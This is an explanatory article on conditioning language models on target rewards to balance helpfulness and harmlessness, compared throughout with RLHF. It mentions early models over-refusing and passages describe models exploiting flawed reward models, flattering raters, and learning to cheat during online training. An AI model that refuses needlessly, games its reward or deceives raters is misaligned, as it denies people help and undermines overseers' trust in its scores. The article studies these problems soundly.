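# Can conditioning language models on desired reward balance several alignment objectives?

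## What is reward conditioning, and which objectives is it meant to balance?

Reward conditioning trains a language model so that users can specify the reward its responses should earn. Trainers label each training text with its reward, a number that rates its quality, and the model learns to predict the text given that number. The user then puts the desired number in the prompt, and the model generates text like the training texts that had similar rewards. If each text has two rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, a single model might in principle produce any mix of the two on request.

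### Language models and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible responses. The model generates text by sampling from this distribution, so two responses to the same question can differ considerably in quality, tone and safety.

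Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make better responses more likely. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response in each pair higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) convert the difference between two scores into a probability, so that a response scoring one point above another should be preferred about 73% of the time.

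The reward model is only a stand-in for human judges, and hard optimisation exploits its mistakes. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a language model against one of them and checked the results with the other. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point the reward model under optimisation gave higher scores than its twin. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model:

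total reward = reward model's score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference is a frozen model, usually the instruction-tuned one from which training started, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Trainers estimate the KL term by summing the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for each generated token. The weight λ can be tiny. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and since their KL term was typically below 100, the penalty typically lowered the score by less than 0.1. They thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

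RLHF in this form delivers one model with one balance between goals, fixed at training time.

### The basic move

Suppose a trainer has two responses to the question "How do I get red wine out of a white tablecloth?" A reward model gives 8 out of 10 to "Blot it, cover it with salt, and rinse with cold water after ten minutes" and 3 to "Wash it". The trainer puts "reward: 8" in front of the question and trains the model, by ordinary next-token prediction, to continue with the first response. The trainer does the same with "reward: 3" and the second response. The poor response stays in the data because it is a valid example of a response that scores 3.

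Suppose a user puts "reward: 8" before a question about how to clean a cast-iron pan. The 8 is the target reward. The achieved reward is the score that the reward model would give the resulting answer, and it may well be 6. The text "reward: 8" is a control token, a piece of input that indicates what kind of text follows. The distribution of responses in the training data is called the behaviour distribution, and the model imitates the part of it with the requested label (the next section gives the formula) rather than searching for high scores. The results therefore depend heavily on coverage, meaning how many training examples there are for each reward. If only three training responses in ten thousand earned a 10, the model has seen very little of what a request for 10 should produce.

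### Where the idea came from

Reward conditioning grew partly out of controllable text generation. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, using control codes to mark the source of each passage. For product reviews, the code could include the star rating. Prompted with "Reviews Rating: 5.0", the model wrote that a hair product "is the best thing on my hair"; with 1.0, it wrote about a flimsy phone case and a waste of money. These ratings measured the reviewer's opinion of the product, so even a one-star review could be very well written. Later work conditions on a rating of the text itself. CTRL also produced coherent text from combinations of codes that had never occurred together in training, such as a politics forum with a French opening. This was an early hint that unseen combinations can work, though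 it rests on a couple of printed samples.

The other root is reinforcement learning, where a program takes a series of actions and collects rewards. The sum of those rewards is the return; for a single scored response, it equals the reward. Standard methods predict rewards, but in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the program desired rewards as input commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The training examples come from the program's record of how much reward it collected between any two past moments. The actions it took between them are treated as the correct answer to a command for exactly that much reward in that much time. By Schmidhuber's count, a run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples. The desired reward in his notation is already a vector, which can have separate entries for pain, energy and time,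 and one of his sample commands asks for little pain and little time at once.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached the same design independently, reasoning that actions that led to a mediocre return are optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. They reported a significant gap between their results and those of the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day. They also found that letting the target multiply the signals in each intermediate layer worked substantially better than adding it as one more input, because this forced the network to use the target.

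Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) combined the two earlier approaches in *Decision Transformer*. They wrote each recorded episode of a game or simulated robot as a sequence of tokens, giving the return still to come, the state and the action at each step, and trained a GPT-style network to predict the actions. At test time, they gave the model the return they wanted and subtracted each reward from it as the reward was received. Achieved returns closely followed target returns on every task, and almost perfectly on some. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model could exceed the best return in its data when given a higher target.

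Chen and colleagues compared the reward-conditioned Decision Transformer with plain imitation of the best episodes in the data. On robot tasks with plentiful data, imitating the top 10% of episodes did just as well, averaging 56.7 against the Decision Transformer's 56.1 on a scale where 100 is an expert. With scarce data, the Decision Transformer did much better, scoring 267.5 against 28.5 in the game Breakout (100 is a professional player), presumably because it could learn from weak episodes too. Someone who has a lot of data and only ever wants the highest reward may therefore gain little from conditioning over simple filtering. The case for conditioning is stronger when data is scarce or when people want to request different levels of reward at different times, as they do when balancing objectives.

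### Why one score is not enough

When a single score combines helpfulness and safety, whoever designs the score decides how to trade one off against the other, and different kinds of responses can earn the same score. A polite refusal to explain how to pick a lock might get 5 out of 10 for being safe but useless, and full instructions might also get 5 for being useful but risky. Conditioning a model on a score of 5 therefore doesn't specify which of the two responses is wanted.

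Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard pair of objectives to balance. *SURF* (2026) adds faithfulness and control of style, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds factuality and diversity. A single score would be enough if these objectives never conflicted, but there is good evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness do.

Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance with any text task and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds helped, as did using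 a larger model. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion).

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that part of this conflict came from how they gathered the data. Their workers marked the worse response to a harmful request, so the data contained little guidance on what a thoughtful reply would look like, and a flat refusal was enough for a high harmlessness score. As a result, some early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

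A later measurement suggests that this flaw doesn't explain everything. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used Phi-2, a small language model, to answer prompts from two datasets, then scored each answer with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The rank correlation between the scores was −0.51 on HH-RLHF, which came from Bai and colleagues' work, and −0.61 on SafeRLHF, where annotators had ranked the same pair of responses once for each goal. Both correlations are well short of −1, so many answers score well on both goals. Errors in the reward models also affect these figures, since the models matched human choices only 73% to 78% of the time.

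In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the conflict inside the reward models themselves. They used six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one separately on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both halves together, with three random seeds each time, which produced 54 reward models. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on some of their tests.

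| Test | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that deserve a refusal | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests that deserve a refusal | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Alarming-sounding but innocent questions | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |

The two specialists succeed and fail on nearly opposite items, and the mixed model performs somewhere between them, sometimes badly. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, of the items at least one specialist got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures make the mixed model look worse than it is, because when two specialists fail on opposite items, at least one is right on almost every item, and no single model could match that. Model size also seems to matter, at least in one family. On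 held-out comparisons, the mixed SmolLM2 model trailed the average of its two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters and by about 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

They then looked for where in the network the interference occurs. For each specialist, they picked out the tenth of neurons with the strongest average activation on its own kind of data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random picks. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons particular to one goal lowered it by about 1 point or less. On harmlessness tests, copying the helpful specialist's activations into the shared neurons tended to push the mixed model in the opposite direction from copying the harmless specialist's (an agreement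 score of −0.50, where −1 is always opposite and random neurons gave +0.375). On helpfulness tests the score was −0.04, near zero, so only the harmlessness results support the claim that the two goals conflict in the same neurons.

This is a reason for reward conditioning to keep a separate reward model for each objective and write several reward values into the prompt, as Rewards-in-Context (2024) does. Separate reward models avoid interference in the scoring, but they don't address the scarcity of responses that are both very helpful and very harmless, which the negative correlations measure.

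### Describing a trade-off

With K objectives, each response has K rewards. A preference vector contains the weight a user gives each objective. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so if helpfulness is the first of two objectives, (0.7, 0.3) gives it 70% of the weight. Scalarization combines the rewards into one number, usually the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K, as in *Meta-Aligner* (2026).

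Suppose a model has four settings with these average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order: A = (9, 2), B = (5, 5), C = (2, 9) and D = (4, 4). B scores higher than D on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose D. None of the other three scores higher than another on both, so they form the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

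With equal weights, A and C each score 5.5 and B scores only 5. No weights make B the winner, although it is the obvious choice for someone who wants a moderate amount of both. This is a known weakness of weighted sums, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes that they can miss solutions where the front bends inwards. In principle, a target reward avoids this problem because a user can ask for (5, 5), but the training data must contain responses like that.

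The approaches also differ in how many models they need, according to Fu and colleagues. Optimising separately for every preference vector takes one model per vector, or eleven models for weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Training one specialist per objective and blending them takes two models for two objectives. Using control tokens in the prompt takes only one model, but adding a new objective means retraining it.

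To compare whole sets of trade-offs, researchers use hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a poor reference point. From (0, 0), the points A, B and C cover an area of 41. Without B the area is 32, and D adds nothing. Moving B out to (6, 6) raises the total to 48. Researchers choose the reference point, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) places it just below the worst value that any of the compared methods reached on each objective. Under that rule, a method's hypervolume depends on which other methods it is compared with, so hypervolumes from different papers are rarely comparable. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for. A model that answered every request for A with C, and every request for C with A, would still score 41. *Which Preferences to Train On?* therefore also reports the reward each user gets, weighted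 by that user's own preference vector and averaged over the vectors tested.

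## What does a reward-conditioned model compute?

With unlimited data and perfect training, a reward-conditioned model would reproduce the behaviour distribution, reweighted by how likely each response is to earn the requested reward. This follows from Bayes' rule. Let P(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data, and P(R | x, y) the probability that this response earns reward R. The chance that an example for x contains both y and R is P(y | x) × P(R | x, y). It is also P(R | x) × P(y | x, R), where P(R | x) is how often responses to x earn R. Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(R | x) gives

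P(y | x, R) = P(y | x) × P(R | x, y) / P(R | x)

A model trained on next-token prediction learns the left-hand side when the reward label comes before the response. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same formula for programs that choose actions.

If the reward model always gives the same response the same score, P(R | x, y) is 1 for responses with the requested score R and 0 otherwise. Conditioning then removes every response with a different score and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. Sampling from the behaviour distribution until a response has the requested score would produce the same distribution. If scores vary, perhaps because human raters disagree, conditioning scales each response's probability in proportion to how often it receives R.

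The formula also applies to each token, with the text so far replacing x and the next token replacing y. At each step, the ideal model raises the probability of tokens that make the requested reward more likely. It therefore has to predict the full answer's score from a partial answer.

### The optimum of RLHF

RLHF with a KL penalty has an ideal result of its own. The weight on the penalty, λ in the earlier formula, usually appears as β in this theory. Among all possible distributions, the one with the highest average reward after the penalty is

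P_RLHF(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here P₀ is the reference model, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Call this distribution p, and let J(q) be the average reward of any distribution q minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Writing out the divergence between q and p gives

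KL(q ‖ p) = log Z − J(q) / β

Since Z doesn't depend on q, J(q) is highest when the divergence from p is lowest. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best q is p.

An ideal reward-conditioned model takes the distribution of responses in its training data and multiplies each response's probability by a factor. An ideal RLHF model does the same to the reference model's distribution. The two starting distributions are the same if trainers collect the data by sampling from the reference model.

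Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the factors exp(r/β) and P(R | x, y) can also be equal. This happens when the reward is the logarithm of P(R | x, y) and β is 1, which turns the RLHF formula into Bayes' rule. Conditioning is in this sense a special case of KL-penalised RLHF, with a reward of minus infinity for any response that can't earn R. In Dymetman's version, valid responses get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0, and the RLHF optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on validity as β goes to zero.

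Real RLHF models can be far from their optimum. With the penalty weight of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰ at the optimum, which is effectively pure maximisation, but training stops long before that. Hubinger and colleagues note in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

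### An example with four responses

Suppose the training data contain four responses to a question about removing a wasp nest. Each response earns a reward of 0 or 1 for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, listed in that order. The reference model gives each response the same probability it has in the data, and RLHF maximises the sum of the two rewards. The table shows each response's probability as a rounded percentage.

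| Response | Rewards | Data | Request (1,1) | Request harmless only | Request helpful only | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (1,0) | 30 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 32 | 27 |
| Hazardous full answer | (0,1) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 43 | 36 |
| Safe useful answer | (1,1) | 5 | 100 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 33 |
| Rambling | (0,0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a reward of (1,1) raises the probability of the safe, useful answer from 5%, its share of the data, to 0.05 × 1 / 0.05 = 1. The other three responses get probability zero because none of them has that reward.

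RLHF gives the safe, useful answer a probability of only 15% at β = 1. That answer scores one point more than the hazardous one, which at this β multiplies its relative odds by e, or about 2.7, but the hazardous answer starts out eight times as common. The safe answer becomes the more likely of the two only when exp(1/β) exceeds 8, which means a β below about 0.48. At β = 0.1, its probability is 99.9%.

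RLHF can therefore reach the same distribution as conditioning, but at β = 1 it stops short because the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. Moving all the probability onto a response that had 5% produces a KL divergence of ln 20, about 3.0, so the conditioned model would score 2 − 3.0 = −1.0 on the RLHF objective, while the unchanged reference model scores 0.8. A target reward is a hard requirement, whereas RLHF weighs the summed reward against a penalty for departing from the reference.

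A reward-conditioned model can match the RLHF optimum, according to an appendix by Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022). The method is to pick a target reward at random, with probability proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(reward/β), and then request that reward from the model. In the example, total rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have frequencies of 25%, 70% and 5%. At β = 1, this method would request them 10%, 75% and 15% of the time, and 15% is exactly the share that RLHF gives the safe useful answer.

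Requesting harmlessness alone mostly produces refusals. The data contain six refusals for every safe useful answer, and both satisfy the request, so the model produces them in the same ratio. Requesting helpfulness alone mostly produces hazardous answers for the same reason. The ideal model doesn't favor answers that score well on objectives the request leaves out. A request for a total reward of 1 would give 43% refusals and 57% hazardous answers.

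The ideal model can also select only from responses in the data. If nobody had ever written the safe useful answer, P(R | x) for (1,1) would be zero and the formula would be undefined. An actual network would still generate something, and networks sometimes generalise beyond their data, as the Decision Transformer did in Seaquest, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. The RLHF formula can't raise a probability from zero either, but this matters less in practice because a language model gives every possible text some probability and RLHF samples new responses during training. It can therefore find a good response that a fixed dataset lacks and make it common.

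### Does conditioning keep responses diverse?

In December 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued that conditioning is better than RLHF for current language models, partly because it preserves variety. In his view, RLHF trains a model to steer text towards outcomes that score well, which leads it to remove any variation that might affect the score. Conditioning would keep that variation, which is useful when people want several continuations to choose from, as in a writing tool that offers a range of suggestions.

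The theory supports Steiner when the KL penalty is absent or very weak. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not prevent it. Suppose the safe useful answer in the example stands for fifty different wordings. Conditioning on (1,1) keeps all fifty in their original proportions, but a model that always repeats one of them earns the same reward, so plain maximisation does not favour either model.

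With a KL penalty, the contrast should vanish for responses with equal rewards, since the RLHF optimum also keeps their original proportions. Dymetman explains that training may still collapse because a network usually can't match the ideal distribution exactly, and when β is small, the objective gives far more weight to a slightly higher share of valid outputs than to variety among them. In a toy case with three valid outputs and two invalid ones, the ideal distribution gives the valid outputs 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate nearly matches these proportions and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. These numbers imply that the second candidate scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.06.

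Reward conditioning avoids this failure because its training loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formulation, the loss is high whenever the model gives a low probability to something that occurs in the data with the requested reward, so leaving out a wording increases the loss. But conditioning doesn't add variety. If 95% of the valid responses in the data use one wording, 95% of the output will too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar problem in RLHF, where a weak penalty or equal rewards can make the target distribution itself narrow.

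The experimental evidence is less favorable to Steiner. One reply to the argument pointed to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model trained to imitate highly rated samples, which gave strikingly repetitive answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed that repetitiveness to RLHF, but was corrected after several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on the model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* adds that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, generally showed no such collapse. There is contrary evidence from GPT-4, whose probabilities became less spread out and less well calibrated after RLHF. Steiner replied that nobody seemed to have checked a properly reward-conditioned model for collapse. That is a fair point, as text-davinci-002 learned only from good samples and had no rating to condition on.

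More recent measurements also give no reason to blame reinforcement learning alone for lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages: imitation of example responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model), and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity during imitation and Instruct during DPO. Reinforcement learning increased Think's diversity of meaning on most tasks. It caused a serious loss only when Instruct trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it erased 37% of the base model's diversity. Reward conditioning is a form of imitation, and imitation can narrow a model this much, so a good training objective does not guarantee varied output.

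### Moderate targets and quantilization

Steiner also argues that maximising a human rating will find responses that fool raters into giving scores they wouldn't give on reflection. Requesting a high rating that people regularly achieve will instead produce mostly responses that deserve it.

The idea resembles quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as the things a human might do, by expected utility, and then picks at random from the top 10%, say. Taylor proved that the expected harm is then at most 10 times that of following the trusted distribution directly, because restricting the choice to the top tenth makes any single action at most 10 times as likely. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

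By Bayes' rule, requesting reward R multiplies the probability of response y to prompt x by P(R | x, y) / P(R | x). The numerator can't exceed 1, so this factor is at most 1 / P(R | x). Suppose one response in a thousand contains a serious flaw that the reward model misses. If a tenth of all responses earn the requested score, at most 1% of the output will have the flaw. If only one in ten thousand earns it, the limit is above 100% and offers no protection, so the target has to be moderate.

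The RLHF optimum has no such fixed limit. Suppose a nonsense response has a probability of one in a million, and a faulty reward model scores it 20 points above every other response. At β = 1, the RLHF formula multiplies its relative odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, which raises its probability to 99.8%. A quantilizer choosing from the top 10% would produce it at most once in 100,000 tries. A model asked for an ordinary good score wouldn't produce it at all, because its score is different.

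The guarantee depends on how good the underlying distribution is. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low utility. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) assumes that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures but won't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Without that assumption, Carey writes, no strategy can assure good performance. The assumption plausibly fails for flattery. If people often flatter each other and raters like it, flattery will be common in the data and even more common among the highly rated responses, so a limit of ten times its starting rate would barely restrict it.

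Steiner had several reservations about conditioning. The most immediate was that it gives the model a harder task and so tends to perform worse, although decision transformers are often somewhat competitive with other methods. A conditioned model also still exploits raters, more so as the requested score rises, because the problem is the highest-scoring behaviour itself, regardless of the training method. Variety seems less valuable in a system that acts in the world than in one that writes text. Steiner also expected that some problems shared by conditioning and RLHF would need feedback that changes how a model generalises. Such feedback fits RLHF better because it requires deliberately departing from the training distribution.

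### Learning from the model's own attempts

A model that conditions on human data can't do much better than the best humans in it. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks proposes to loosen this limit by letting the model act, recording its actions and rewards, and adding them to its training data. The data then gradually shift towards higher rewards. Marks considers setting the target reward at a fixed value, at a percentile of the rewards seen so far (such as the 95th), or by the exponential lottery described above. Marks is nervous about the lottery, which behaves most like a maximiser, and prefers the percentile target, which is a form of quantilizer.

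Marks hopes that a model will pick up values from human data even if nobody wrote them into the reward. If the people in the data never knock over a vase, a model that imitates them probably won't either, whether or not the reward penalizes it. New behaviour should also spread slowly, because the model at first assigns it a low probability, and that would give people time to rate bad behaviour poorly. Marks suggests that half the training data could always come from humans. The proposal needs tasks that humans can already demonstrate safely, and Marks concedes that with enough online training a model could learn to treat cheating as both normal and highly rewarded.

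One critic replied that a capable model might need to see a successful cheat only once to start cheating. If scores usually fall near 100 and a single attempt earns 10,000, the model could revise its whole estimate of the possible rewards and aim for the new maximum from then on. Marks answered that the model instead learns to behave like past attempts that earned the requested reward, rather than to do whatever makes that reward most likely. If the memory holds 10,000 attempts and one of them is a cheat, the top 5% contains 500 attempts, and a model that always cheated when asked for a top score would predict 499 of them badly.

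Bayes' rule supports Marks's claim for the ideal model, which would cheat on 0.2% of requests. The slow spread is less reassuring over several rounds. If 10,000 new attempts replaced the whole memory each round, and cheats always outscored honest attempts, the rate would rise from 0.2% to 4%, then 80%, then 100%. If half the memory remained human data, the rate would rise from 0.2% to 2%, then 20%, then 100%. People would have a couple of rounds to notice the increase.

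According to another reply, a long series of actions, each of which a human might plausibly take, can add up to a plan that no human would follow. Quantilizers share this difficulty.

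## What happens when quality labels are used from the start of pretraining?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Developers usually introduce human preferences afterwards, in a much shorter stage called fine-tuning, so the model learns to imitate insults, leaked addresses and sloppy code before it learns not to. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) labelled the pretraining text itself, so that the model could learn from bad text without producing it by default.

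### Good and bad tokens

Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences, or lines of code, and scored each one automatically. They put a "good" token before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model learned to predict both the text and these tokens. To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and set the probability of the bad one to zero, so the model couldn't switch to text labelled bad partway through. Labelling sentences or lines worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, as CTRL had done.

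This is reward conditioning with only two reward levels. The researchers labeled the text once, before training, whereas Quark, a 2022 method, repeatedly samples new text from the model and labels it.

The study tested the method on three tasks. For toxicity, the scorer was a classifier trained mainly on online comments. For personal information, a detector counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For Python code, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the language's style guide. In the last two tasks, text received the bad token if it had even one detected fault. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The table lists the five ways of using the scores that the study compared with ordinary pretraining, which ignores the scores.

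| Objective | What it does with the scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts a good or bad token before each piece | On the Pareto front in all three tasks |
| Filtering | Drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest | Best or second best at avoiding bad output, but the largest loss of capability in two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring pieces | Strong on toxicity, weak on the other two |
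| Reward-weighted regression | Gives high-scoring pieces more weight in training | Slightly less bad output, much lower capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, after subtracting the score it expected | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

The Pareto front here has bad output on one axis and capability on the other. The researchers measured capability mainly by how closely a model's output distribution matched that of GPT-3, a far larger model.

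With conditional training, the average toxicity score of 4,096 generated samples fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Toxicity was still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have lowered it further.

Conditional training with the good token caused little loss of capability on ordinary language tasks. On GLUE, a set of text classification tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning and the personal-information model averaged 72.5, against 72.1 for ordinary pretraining. Conditional training was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, it did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering or either regression method. The labels in this task measured style, so the good token marked well-styled code,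 whether or not it worked.

The study also checked whether a properly conditioned model loses variety, a test Steiner thought was missing. The conditioned models' samples were somewhat less diverse than those from ordinary pretraining, but diversity did not collapse.

### Early labels and late labels

Korbak and colleagues tested whether timing matters by taking ordinary models that had finished half or nine tenths of their training and adding quality labels for the remainder. On personal information, the bad-output score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The gap on toxicity was also significant. Even the last tenth is a large share, since fine-tuning at the time typically used less than 2% of the training budget.

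The comparison has some weaknesses. Adding two new tokens to a trained model made it noticeably worse for about the first 100 million training tokens, or roughly a third of the shorter run. The models with late labels also saw fewer labels in total, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. The late-label models are therefore a weak stand-in for RLHF as developers practise it.

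The researchers then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, reusing the most successful ones as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditioned models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. But the rate of bad output kept rising with every round, without clearly leveling off.

Average scores also don't show how a model behaves in the worst cases. On the most effective toxicity prompts printed in the study, the ordinary model's average score was 0.96 and the conditioned model's was 0.16. For personal information, the conditioned model scored higher, at 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model.

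### One preference against capability

Each of these models had labels for a single preference, which the researchers weighed against capability. This is a different problem from balancing two preferences, because capability had no token. The researchers hoped to preserve it, but nobody could request more or less of it.

A model with labels for both toxicity and personal information would need four combinations of tokens. Users want text free of both, which is presumably very common on the web, so the model would have plenty of examples to learn from. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to combine because they are negatively correlated. The study is good evidence that a label can suppress one fault with little downside, but it provides little evidence about whether two labels still work when their objectives conflict.

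### Labels for sources and labels for danger

Google adopted a version of the method within months. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 model got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. This is the clearest sign of use in a large commercial model. However, *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers prepare their training data, notes that Google gave too few details about the tokens for anyone to reproduce the method.

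Some labels don't require a scorer. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's source web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain text for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tasks. A model trained without the addresses scored 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to do as well. Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

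The web addresses could also be used to steer the model's output. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced toxicity several-fold compared with giving no address. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses, such as one for a quiz site, also worked, so the model had learned something about what addresses imply and not only a list of known sites.

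The final phase on plain text was essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training did much worse when used without an address, scoring 28.8 instead of 42.7 on hard science questions. Korbak and colleagues had encountered a milder form of this problem and left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved capability.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scattered a warning tag through each unsafe passage, at 5% of its positions, and left safe text untagged. When the model generates an answer, a search procedure computes how likely the tag is to be the next token after each of several continuations, then discards the half where it is most likely. Users therefore don't have to request safe output.

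The tag was one of several measures used in training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Maini and colleagues tested each one by fine-tuning the finished model on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to erode safety training, and then measuring how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
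| With unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| With the warning tag added | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything, presumably because the safest text had no examples of what the model was supposed to refuse. This supports the idea behind conditioning, that labeled bad text is more useful than no bad text. Placing tags at 5% of positions worked better than at 3% or 10%.

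When the researchers added the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as with early tags. But that model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten texts and refusals, so timing may explain only part of the gap. The drop from 20.0% to about 8% is a fairer measure of the tag's effect. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, all versions with ordinary safety training complied with almost no harmful requests, so a test then would not have shown the difference.

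Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about whether helpfulness declines. Their introduction mentions a modest loss from unnecessary refusals, but they found no such loss when they tested 300 harmless requests.

### A separate channel for the control

The Mancelle models of November 2026 extend the idea from two labels to hundreds, and move the labels out of the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start from the observation that a language model constantly guesses what kind of text it is reading. Suppose the training data come from Wikipedia and Reddit, and f stands for the source. A model that sees only text predicts

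p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

with the sum running over both sources. Whoever writes the text controls the guess p(f | text), and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can tip it. If the model receives f as an input, it no longer has to guess.

Mancelle receives this input through a second network, the encoder, which reads only the labels. Every layer of the main network can use the encoder's output, but no information flows back to the encoder. Text in the prompt therefore can't change how the encoder represents the labels, though it can still affect how the main network uses that representation.

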